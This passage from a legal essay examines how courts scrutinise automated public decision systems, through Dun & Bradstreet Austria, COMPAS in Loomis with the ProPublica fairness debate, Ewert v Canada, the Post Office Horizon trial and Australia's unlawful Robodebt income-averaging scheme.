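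The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. The case concerned a private credit check. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment that she could not pay. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had supplied the assessment, resisted explaining it, citing trade secrecy. The information it eventually gave CK suggested instead that her credit was good.

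The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The company might be able to comply by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could be decisive for Nora, because if the agency told her that she would have qualified with half the recorded income, she would immediately check the income figure.

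The judges ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded trade secrets from access as a general rule, and the judges ruled that national law cannot do this.

The ruling matters for public bodies because the same right of access applies to them, and many buy their software from private companies. A benefits agency in the EU cannot refuse a request just by citing its supplier's trade secrets. However, EU governments can restrict access by law for certain public purposes, including taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision may not apply if an official played a real part in making it. British courts can take the ruling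 into account but are not bound by it.

The Spanish and EU rulings differ because they dealt with different problems. Civio wanted to check a program that decided thousands of applications, and the Spanish court insisted on code. CK needed to understand one result, and the EU court thought a formula might be useless for that. The Spanish judges themselves noted that the GDPR's duty to explain is not a duty to provide code. But an explanation is only as reliable as the organisation giving it. CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation did not fit the refusal, but a false explanation that did fit would be much harder to detect.

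### Secrecy, security and gaming

Agencies that refuse access tend to cite suppliers' trade secrets, security, or the fear that people will game the system. The strength of each objection depends on the software.

The trade secrets argument is weakest when the agency chose to buy a product it could not inspect. In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to facial recognition by South Wales Police, the manufacturer would not reveal the software's training data. The Court of Appeal thought the company's position might be understandable, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software was not biased and had failed to do so. A federal judge in Houston reasoned similarly in a case about teacher performance scores calculated with a secret formula, saying that the supplier could keep the formula secret but the school district might have to stop using it. Both approaches rightly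 place the burden of secrecy on the public body, which, unlike a claimant, can demand inspection rights before it signs a contract.

Gaming is a more serious concern with fraud models. Dishonest claimants who learn that a model never flags claims below a certain amount can stay just under it. France's family benefits agency released old versions of its scoring code but withheld the current one. Secrecy does little to prevent gaming of eligibility rules such as BOSCO's, because anyone can already read them in the regulations.

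Courts can often order limited disclosure without making the material public. In *State v Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant's experts access to the source code of DNA analysis software under a protective order, which restricts what they may do with the code. Such access gives the claimant a chance to test the system without revealing the code to competitors, but it does little for the wider public. If Spain's ministry insists on confidentiality, Civio may be able to find further errors in BOSCO but not publish the code that proves them.

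Showing the material only to the judge protects secrets better, but it loses the main benefit of a hearing, which is that an opponent with an interest in finding mistakes examines the evidence. A court that does this with software should at least appoint an independent expert.

### Making an audit part of candour

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose a more systematic approach for Britain: an algorithmic audit that would examine the code, the data, and how officials use and manage the system in practice. Its findings would reach the court as part of the duty of candour, and technical experts would help the judges interpret them. Without an audit, courts may start from the old common law presumption that a computer works properly unless someone proves otherwise, and the claimant has no evidence to do so.

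An audit could also settle many disputes about secrecy, since the auditor could see the supplier's code without the claimant seeing it. The government would find it hard to object in principle, because its 2021 guidance recommended regular reviews of automated systems. If an agency has already audited a system and the results are relevant to a claim, the case for disclosing them is very strong, and the existing duty arguably requires it.

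Requiring a new audit for each claim is harder to justify. The duty of candour requires an agency to explain what it knows and make proper enquiries, but it has never clearly required the agency to commission new research. An audit would cost money and could take longer than the rest of the case. It might also be wasted in Nora's dispute over monthly income, where the question is what the statute allows.

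Auditors may also lack independence. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards accept that many kinds of organisation could carry out audits, and that the practice is still limited. An agency that picks the auditor and defines the questions could produce a reassuring report that never examines the claimant's problem. That report might give the court less reason to order disclosure. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards also acknowledge that agencies may still refuse, on grounds such as national security, to reveal how a system works.

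The proposal would work better if audits happened before anyone sued. The same article calls for compulsory impact assessments, covering equality and human rights as well as data protection, before an agency deploys a system. Regular independent audits after deployment would give claimants a dated record of what the agency knew, which the agency would then only have to disclose under its duty of candour. Claimants would still need a way to test the auditor's work. The Spanish judges ordered access to BOSCO's code partly because no independent body was checking such programs, so a weak audit regime could give other governments an argument for keeping their code closed.

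## Testing whether the system is accurate: COMPAS and expert evidence

Code and documents help a claimant only if somebody can use them to show that the system makes mistakes. Nora's payslips would show that her income was miscalculated, but a risk score is much harder to prove wrong. If a tool rates a man as high risk and he never offends again, the score may still have been a fair estimate, because many people in any high-risk group don't reoffend. Testing the tool means comparing thousands of people's scores with what they went on to do, and hardly any defendants can arrange that.

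### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. They believed he had driven the car, but Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the plea agreement let the judge take the other three into account.

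Before the sentencing, the state's corrections department wrote a report on Loomis and attached an assessment from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The department warned in its report that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in deciding the right sentence.

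The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and record under supervision, and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge knew how the tool had turned his answers into scores. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and could badly overestimate a person's risk. Thompson pointed out that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he would have passed the same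 sentence without the score. An appeal court then referred the due process question to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

### The ruling and its warnings

Loomis lost in July 2016. In the main opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) accepted that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis relied on earlier cases in which judges had used reports that the defendant never saw. Bradley thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve previous arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes.

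This part of the reasoning is weak because Loomis could check whether COMPAS had the right number of arrests, but not how much each arrest added to his score or whether the score predicted anything. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, which American judges use to keep unreliable expert evidence out of trials. The court didn't consider the point because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

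The published research was mixed. A New York study found the accuracy of the general reoffending score satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study found that the general score reached 0.70, the conventional standard for accuracy, and the violence score did not. A value of 0.70 means that if you pick one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time; 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Wisconsin had not yet completed a validation study on its own population. Bradley summarised the research but added that the court was "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of it.

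Loomis's second argument was that COMPAS describes groups, whereas a sentence must fit the individual. Northpointe conceded the point about groups in its guide. The corrections department also acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision could score medium or high for risk of violence without having committed a violent offence. Bradley answered that a sentence is still individual if the judge weighs the score with other facts.

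Loomis's third argument concerned gender. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that the tool only compared men with men and women with women. Nobody could settle which was right because the method was secret, and the court ruled without knowing. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that, in any case, Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

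The court allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS, within limits. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
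- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

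These limits are hard to reconcile with what happened to Loomis. His judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation, which is very close to using it to decide whether to imprison him. The court was satisfied because the judge said, after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that the score had made no difference. Nobody can test such a statement. Loomis's lawyer also weakened the challenge by conceding that he would not have contested the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

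Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. The main opinion still cites the company's publications. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. She would have required sentencing judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

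### Why warnings are not a test

An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings are unlikely to work. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" isn't told which studies or how serious the questions are, and so can't tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. The comment also cites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees even when it is poor evidence. It argues that excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies were available, would have been better. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), said that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect that the system is malfunctioning.

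These criticisms are convincing. A useful warning would include figures, such as how many Wisconsin offenders with a score of eight committed another crime within two years, and how many with a score of three did. A judge could use these figures without statistical training, and a defence lawyer could ask where they came from. Abrahamson's proposal has the same problem, because a judge cannot record the strengths and weaknesses of a tool that nobody has tested locally.

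The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place. The vendor treated the outcome as an endorsement. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published under the equivant brand, which now sells COMPAS, says that the state "can continue to use COMPAS to aid judges with sentencing decisions".

Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. In its report on re-entry programmes for the 2025 fiscal year, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections says it uses the tool to assess people's risk of reoffending and identify their needs, starting when they arrive. The results influence every later stage, including which programmes people join and how closely staff supervise them. Loomis did not challenge those uses, so the ruling's limits on using COMPAS in sentencing do little for a prisoner whose score affects whether they get a place on a programme.

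One of the court's warnings may have been going out of date when the court wrote it. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming*, a notice that the Wisconsin Department of Corrections issued to staff in January 2016, concerned norming the tool for the state. Norming determines which group the tool ranks a person against, so a local norm can move someone from medium to high risk even if their answers stay the same. Norming doesn't show whether people with high scores reoffend, which would take a validation study.

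Secrecy proved easier to overcome in a civil lawsuit than at a sentencing hearing. In *Flores v Stanford*, a federal case about parole for people imprisoned in New York for crimes they committed as children, a magistrate judge in 2021 ordered Northpointe to give data and models behind COMPAS to the plaintiffs' expert under a protective order. Unlike most people awaiting sentence, the plaintiffs had lawyers who could issue a subpoena and an expert who could use the material it produced.

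### ProPublica, Northpointe and the arithmetic

In May 2016, seven weeks after the hearing in *Loomis*, the American news organisation ProPublica published the study that made COMPAS famous. ProPublica had obtained the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether 7,214 of them were charged with a new crime within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of the black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones had received medium or high scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of the black defendants and 47.7% of the white ones had received low scores.

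Northpointe's researchers replied that July that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. They thought the proper test was whether flagged defendants were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so by that measure the tool was not biased against black defendants.

Both sets of figures are correct. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many COMPAS had flagged, which is the false positive rate. Northpointe started with the people COMPAS had flagged and asked how many reoffended. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how the two are connected:

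False positive rate = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag.

Suppose that, by Northpointe's standard, a tool works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and it misses 35% of the reoffenders (FNR = 0.35). The groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending.

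In the first group, 500 of the 1,000 people reoffend, and the tool flags 65% of them, or 325 people. Those 325 must make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it must flag about 542 people in total, including about 217 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore about 43%, or 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend.

In the second group, 30% reoffend. The tool flags 325 people, including 195 of the 300 who reoffend and 130 of the 700 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 19%. Someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

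Adjusting the tool to equalise the false positive rates would make another measure worse. To bring the first group's rate down to 19% while keeping its flags equally reliable, the tool would have to miss about 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Alternatively, it could flag many more people in the second group, raising that group's rate to 43%, but then only about 39% of those flagged would reoffend. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes, it cannot equalise the false positive rate, the share of reoffenders missed and the reliability of its flags all at once. In ProPublica's sample, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the formula reproduces the gap the reporters found.

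The base rates are open to dispute. ProPublica could count only new criminal charges, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference in reoffending between the groups. The economist Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended, but hardly changes the gap in false positive rates.

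An expert can calculate the effects of applying each definition of equality, but cannot tell a court which one the law requires. If the law requires that people who would not have reoffended face the same risk of being wrongly flagged whatever their group, ProPublica's figures matter most. If it requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it, Northpointe's do. The Wisconsin warning about minority offenders doesn't resolve this question. A judge deciding whether to send someone to prison has good reason to care most about wrongful flags, since each one may take away years of a person's freedom, but an official offering places on a voluntary training course might reasonably care more about the people the tool misses. A legislature or agency should make that choice openly before it buys a tool, but in practice the vendor often makes it by setting the score at which "high risk" begins.

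### Was COMPAS better than guessing?

ProPublica and Northpointe argued mainly about how the errors were distributed. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined how accurate the predictions were, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They recruited people online to guess whether 1,000 of the Broward defendants would reoffend within two years, based on short descriptions giving each defendant's age, sex and criminal history. The majority guess of about 20 people per defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as either.

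The experiment used scores from 2013 and 2014, so its results don't show how newer tools perform. The participants also learned after each guess whether they had been right, which is help that judges don't get. In 2020 a team including the statistician Sharad Goel repeated the study and found that people did worse than COMPAS and similar tools in some more realistic conditions, such as when they got no feedback.

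The finding about the simple formula has held up better. The justices in *Loomis* could have known of a similar result, because Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted as well as COMPAS did. If four facts that anyone can look up predict equally well, accuracy is a very weak reason for keeping a formula secret.

### Who has to do the checking: *Ewert v Canada*

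Canada's Supreme Court dealt with untested tools very differently in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The Correctional Service of Canada assessed him with five tools that estimate psychopathy or the risk of further offending. Assessors could score these tools without software, but the tools raised the same statistical problem as COMPAS. Their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody knew whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Poor results could affect a prisoner's security level and chance of parole.

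Both sides called experts at the trial. The judge preferred Ewert's, who testified that the tools were more likely to give wrong results when used on people from a different culture. But the Federal Court of Appeal overturned the ruling because Ewert had not proved that the tools produced false results for Indigenous prisoners. He had little means of proving this, because it would have taken a large study of prisoners' records. The prison service held those records and had not done such a study.

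The Supreme Court ruled for Ewert by seven votes to two. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The majority held that this duty covers test results. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 but kept using the tools without doing the research that would confirm or dispel them. The majority found that this breached the duty, whether or not the tools were biased. The dissenting judges read the statute more narrowly, as a duty to keep accurate records that did not cover a test's scientific validity.

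Ewert's victory was limited. He lost his constitutional claims, partly for lack of evidence about the tools' effects. The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not order a new assessment or stop the service from using the tools. Still, its reasoning solves a problem that defeated Loomis. Wisconsin had also put a tool into use without a completed local validation study, and its court responded by telling judges that the study was missing. The Canadian court instead held the agency responsible for checking its tools. The judges only had to decide whether the service had made a reasonable effort to find out if the tools were accurate, which is the kind of question courts routinely answer. They did not have to assess the tools' accuracy themselves, which they were poorly placed to do.

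A statute made this possible by imposing an express duty that many agencies do not have. Equality law can have a similar effect. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025) reads *Bridges* as requiring police to make positive enquiries about bias.

### The Horizon trial

Judges can examine a complex system in depth when they have enough help. In 2019 the High Court in London held a separate trial on the reliability of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, as part of a lawsuit by about 550 branch managers. The hearings ran from March to July and were interrupted when the Post Office tried to have the judge removed for bias. The judge, Peter Fraser, was then in charge of the Technology and Construction Court, whose judges regularly deal with failed software projects.

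Jason Coyne, the managers' computer expert, worked through thousands of Fujitsu's fault records. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, relied partly on a statistical argument that bugs were very unlikely to explain the managers' shortfalls. The two wrote joint statements of what they agreed on, and lawyers cross-examined both of them and Fujitsu's engineers. Fraser rejected Worden's statistics because they rested on unsound assumptions. He went through 29 alleged bugs in a technical appendix, and concluded that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts from outside the branch without the manager knowing.

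The same court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same software twelve years earlier. Lee Castleton, a branch manager from Yorkshire, represented himself at trial and had no computer expert when he disputed a shortfall of about £25,000. The judge found no flaw in Horizon and held him liable, and the costs order of about £321,000 bankrupted him. The outcome differed in 2019 mostly because the managers had more money, from an investor who funded their case in return for a share of any winnings. When the Post Office settled for £57.75 million that December, legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it.

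A challenge to a benefits algorithm would rarely attract that kind of investment, and judicial review offers no comparable trial. Horizon was also easier to test. Accounts have a right answer, so an expert who finds that a program entered a transaction twice has found a fault. But a program can work as designed when it produces a fraud score of 0.7, and the score can still be a poor guide to who is committing fraud.

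### The presumption that computers work

Castleton's difficulties arose partly because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. From 1984 prosecutors had to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission thought this too burdensome, because even a sound case could fail on a technicality. In 1997 it recommended abolishing the requirement, and Parliament did so in 1999. The courts then applied an older presumption that mechanical instruments work properly, which they had previously used for devices such as traffic lights.

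In theory, a defendant needs only some evidence of a fault to make the other side prove that the system was reliable. But the other side or its supplier usually holds that evidence, as Fujitsu held Horizon's error log.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the rule. The Ministry proposed focusing on evidence generated by software such as Horizon and excluding material that a device merely records or stores, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The exclusion is sensible, because having to prove the reliability of every phone would slow down the criminal courts. However, the call for evidence covers only criminal proceedings, not benefit appeals or judicial reviews, so a reform based on it would not help Nora directly.

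She may not need it for her income, because her payslips are enough to rebut the presumption. The presumption is almost irrelevant to the fraud flag, because it concerns malfunction, and a learned model that wrongly flags thousands of honest people may be running exactly as its designers intended. She needs a rule about who must show that the model is accurate. In his November 2025 lecture, Sales warned that courts might require a claimant to prove that an entire system is flawed, which would further protect the agency. He noted that judges already draw adverse conclusions when a party could call a witness to explain something and chooses not to. If judges applied the same approach to software, an agency with no test results to show could not expect the benefit of the doubt.

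### Where a court could get its expertise

Evidence about a system's accuracy usually comes from an expert hired by each side. The advantage is that someone is paid to look for mistakes, as Coyne was, and the other side can question the answers. This works badly when only one side can afford an expert. Courts normally admit little expert evidence in judicial review, but Sales expects that they will have to hear more of it about algorithms and sometimes allow cross-examination. They already make an exception where a claimant alleges a serious technical error in the reasoning behind a decision. In his 2024 lecture, Sales suggested a cheaper alternative, in which the judge directs the two sides to agree a statement of how the system operates and what its tendencies are. That could save days of argument, but the statement can contain only what the agency knows and the claimant is able to question.

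A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. American federal judges have an express power to do this, and English civil judges can direct the parties to share one expert or appoint an assessor to advise the court. One report costs less than two and gives a poor claimant the same help as a rich agency. The main objection is that a judge who doesn't understand the subject will probably adopt whatever the neutral expert concludes. If that expert overlooks something, there may be nobody able to notice. The parties should therefore be able to question the expert, and a claimant may still need technical advice to know what to ask.

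Tribunals can also put the expert on the panel. British tribunals that hear disability benefit appeals usually sit with a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability. A member trained in statistics could see that an agency's claim of "90% accuracy" is meaningless without the base rate, because if one claim in ten is fraudulent, a program that never flags anyone is 90% accurate. But most benefit appeals turn on payslips or medical records, so a permanent technical member would be idle much of the time, and people with these skills can earn far more elsewhere. The arrangement could also be unfair, because a panel member's private knowledge can influence the result without either side hearing it. The tribunal would have to tell the parties about any technical point it had in mind and let them respond.

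In a 2019 lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, Sales proposed a public commission of programmers, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, to examine important algorithms before and after organisations put them into use. He compared it to a constitutional court for software. The commission would see commercially sensitive code in confidence, invite comments from outside groups and publish as much of its findings as it could. A court could refer questions about code to the commission, and the commission could refer questions about human rights to the court.

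Sales raised several objections himself. The commission would be expensive, although he thought the cost proportionate to the risks. It would need some way to find the important algorithms among the huge number in use. It would also mean one expert elite monitoring another, and he thought openness could reduce this danger but not remove it. A further difficulty is that a commission that had approved a system before its launch would be awkwardly placed to advise a court hearing a claim that the system was unlawful. Using separate teams for the two roles would help, as would giving claimants a right to challenge the commission's findings.

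His 2024 and 2025 lectures mention the commission only in a footnote, as a possible place to send cases about system-wide faults. The footnote accompanies his discussion of a 2021 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court warned that courts are not well equipped for the statistical exercise of deciding whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. That weakness is the best argument for reviving the proposal. Every tribunal and court that later considered DWP's advances model could rely on one competent examination of it by the commission, whereas the parties' experts would have to start again in each case. The commission could report how often the model wrongly flags honest people from different groups. Parliament or the courts would still have to decide how many wrongful flags the law should tolerate.

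## Checking whether the law allowed the calculation: Robodebt

A court doesn't need to know how accurate a system is if the software breaks the statute's rule for the calculation. Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, had this flaw. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, recorded that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

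### How averaging created false debts

People on Australia's main unemployment benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services, commonly known as Centrelink, reduced their payment for any fortnight in which they earned more than a set amount. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, which often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the recipient had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference. If they didn't, it treated the averaged figure as their real income and calculated a debt.

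Take someone who earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, when she claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing and correctly reporting nothing. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the department assumes that she earned $1,000 in each one. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. The calculation is then:

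Supposed overpayment per fortnight = ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450

Supposed debt = $450 × 13 = $5,850

She owes nothing, but a man who earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for 13 of those fortnights and reported no income would owe $5,850. The tax office has the same annual total for both, so no program can distinguish them using that total alone. Distinguishing them would take payslips, bank statements or other evidence of when each earned the money.

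Human Services tested the method in 2014, before the scheme began, by comparing averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual ones, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure shows that averaging rarely gave the right answer, but not how large the differences were or how many people owed less than the averaged amount.

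The more familiar error rate of 20% understated the problem. Critics used that figure because about 80% of the first letters sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, but those debts could also be wrong, since averaging could have produced them.

### What the statute required

Under section 1223 of the Social Security Act 1991, a person who receives a benefit she is not entitled to owes the money back. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, so the department needed evidence of what she had earned in the fortnights when it paid her. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that nobody can be satisfied about what a person earned in a particular past fortnight by averaging an annual figure.

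To check whether the law allowed the calculation, a tribunal member needed the Act, the tax office's income total and a worksheet showing identical earnings in every fortnight. The source code would have added nothing. No one needed a statistician, as Loomis did to challenge his COMPAS score, because the question was whether the department had proved this person's debt, not how often averaging went wrong for others.

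Officials argued in an internal paper of June 2014 that legislation was no barrier because section 1068-G8 of the Act already allowed averaging. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme called this a complete misunderstanding, since the section allows a form of averaging only in the circumstances it describes.

The department's practical argument was better. It had used averaging for years, gave people a chance to correct the figures, and described averaging as a last resort. Someone who has her payslips can usually say what she earned more easily than a government office can. The commission accepted that averaging could be legitimate when other evidence, such as the recipient's own confirmation, showed that she had earned a regular income. Before 2015, officials had mostly used averaging this way, and relatively seldom. Under Robodebt, the department could average a recipient's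 income just because she had not answered.

In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, so a "last resort" that applied to everyone who stayed silent was bound to become routine. In effect, recipients had to disprove debts that the department had not shown they owed. After the pilot, Parliament also removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts, which meant that people could have to account for jobs they had left long before.

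### Hundreds of unpublished rulings

People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) for merits review. Its members began rejecting averaged debts in 2016. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years, concluded that averaging was not a lawful way to establish a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

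All five came before the AAT's first tier, which sat in private and did not publish its social security decisions. Each ruling bound the department only in the case of the person who had appealed. Human Services did not appeal against Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed, and it kept averaging other people's income.

An appeal would have gone to the AAT's second tier, which publishes its decisions. From there the dispute could have reached the Federal Court, and the department would have had to follow that court's reading of the Act in every case. Claimants who had won had nothing to appeal against, so only the government, which kept losing, could decide whether a higher body would consider the question. The commission found that by not appealing, the government had protected itself from the bad publicity that would have come from people knowing what the tribunal was saying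 and how often.

Because the first tier published nothing, even the number of rulings is uncertain. In *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, the minister Bill Shorten told Parliament that Carney had identified 210 tribunal cases. The commission's final count was about twice as high. The Canberra Times gives it as 431 cases in which the tribunal, because the department had used averaging, was not satisfied that a debt was accurate. Shorten gave it as 424 in another answer, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney's figure is probably lower because an outsider could not compile a full list of private rulings, whereas a royal commission can compel the government to produce documents.

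The commission also counted 114 decisions in which members had accepted averaging. Adding these to the 431 gives 545 cases, of which the department lost about 79%. Some of the 114 may have been right on their facts, but the commission found that the members had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. Publishing Carney's decisions would have helped here too, because members who had never seen his reasoning could not follow it or explain why they disagreed. According to Shorten, whose party had opposed the government that created the scheme, the government's lawyers appeared in more than 500 cases without once citing a law that justified averaging.

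Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran the department's internal reviews in 2017, told the commission that she had not read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her explanation that the AAT made about 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people could not read them all. This is unconvincing, because 13,000 decisions shared equally come to about 33 a year for each employee. Her staff had other work, but the department only needed a few people to pick out the cases it had lost and ask why it kept losing them. According to the Goulburn Post, Bundy agreed at the hearing that averaging could produce inaccurate figures.

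Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, when the government did not renew it. The commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed Carney to criticise the scheme in public, which he did in a 2018 journal article. That article and another tribunal ruling prompted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits legislation, to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm advised in an August 2018 draft that the averaging was not permitted. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

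### Two test cases and a concession

Two women supported by Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that funds and provides legal help, took the question to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019 over an alleged debt of about $4,000. The department then recalculated her debt, cancelled it, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The Home Office responded similarly to the challenge to its visa-sorting tool, but it stopped using the tool, while Robodebt continued.

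Deanna Amato's case was harder to end by dropping the debt, because the government had already taken her tax refund of about $1,700 towards an alleged debt of about $2,750. When officials obtained proper evidence of her earnings, they reduced the debt to almost nothing and returned her money, but she could still claim interest for the time they had kept it. In September 2019, while her case was under way, the Solicitor-General advised the government that income averaging alone could not support a debt.

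On 18 November the government conceded that it could not defend the case, and it abandoned the scheme the next morning (Carney, 2020). Eight days later, the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to, declaring the demand to Amato invalid because the department had no material capable of showing that she owed the debt.

No judge therefore heard the government defend Robodebt and then decided whether it was lawful. There is still little doubt that it was unlawful, since a court should not declare a decision invalid just because the parties ask it to, and the government's advisers had reached the same view. But a contested judgment would have explained how much more evidence an agency needs before it may rely on an average. It would also have bound future governments to a court's reasoning instead of to one government's concession. A judgment in Masterton's case might have come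 months earlier, while the department was still sending out demands.

### The first settlement

A class action against the government began on the day the scheme ended. The six lead applicants argued that the government had been unjustly enriched by money it had no right to collect. They also claimed damages for negligence, including for the stress and stigma the demands had caused. In May 2020 the government announced that it would repay an estimated $721 million to about 373,000 people, which left compensation as the main issue. The two sides settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, and the government agreed to pay about $112 million on top of the refunds.

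Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, approved the settlement that June. As part of it, the government consented to a declaration that extended the result in Amato's case to everyone in the class action. A debt decision was invalid if four conditions applied:

- The person's benefit depended on fortnightly income.
- The department assumed that she had earned more in a fortnight than she reported.
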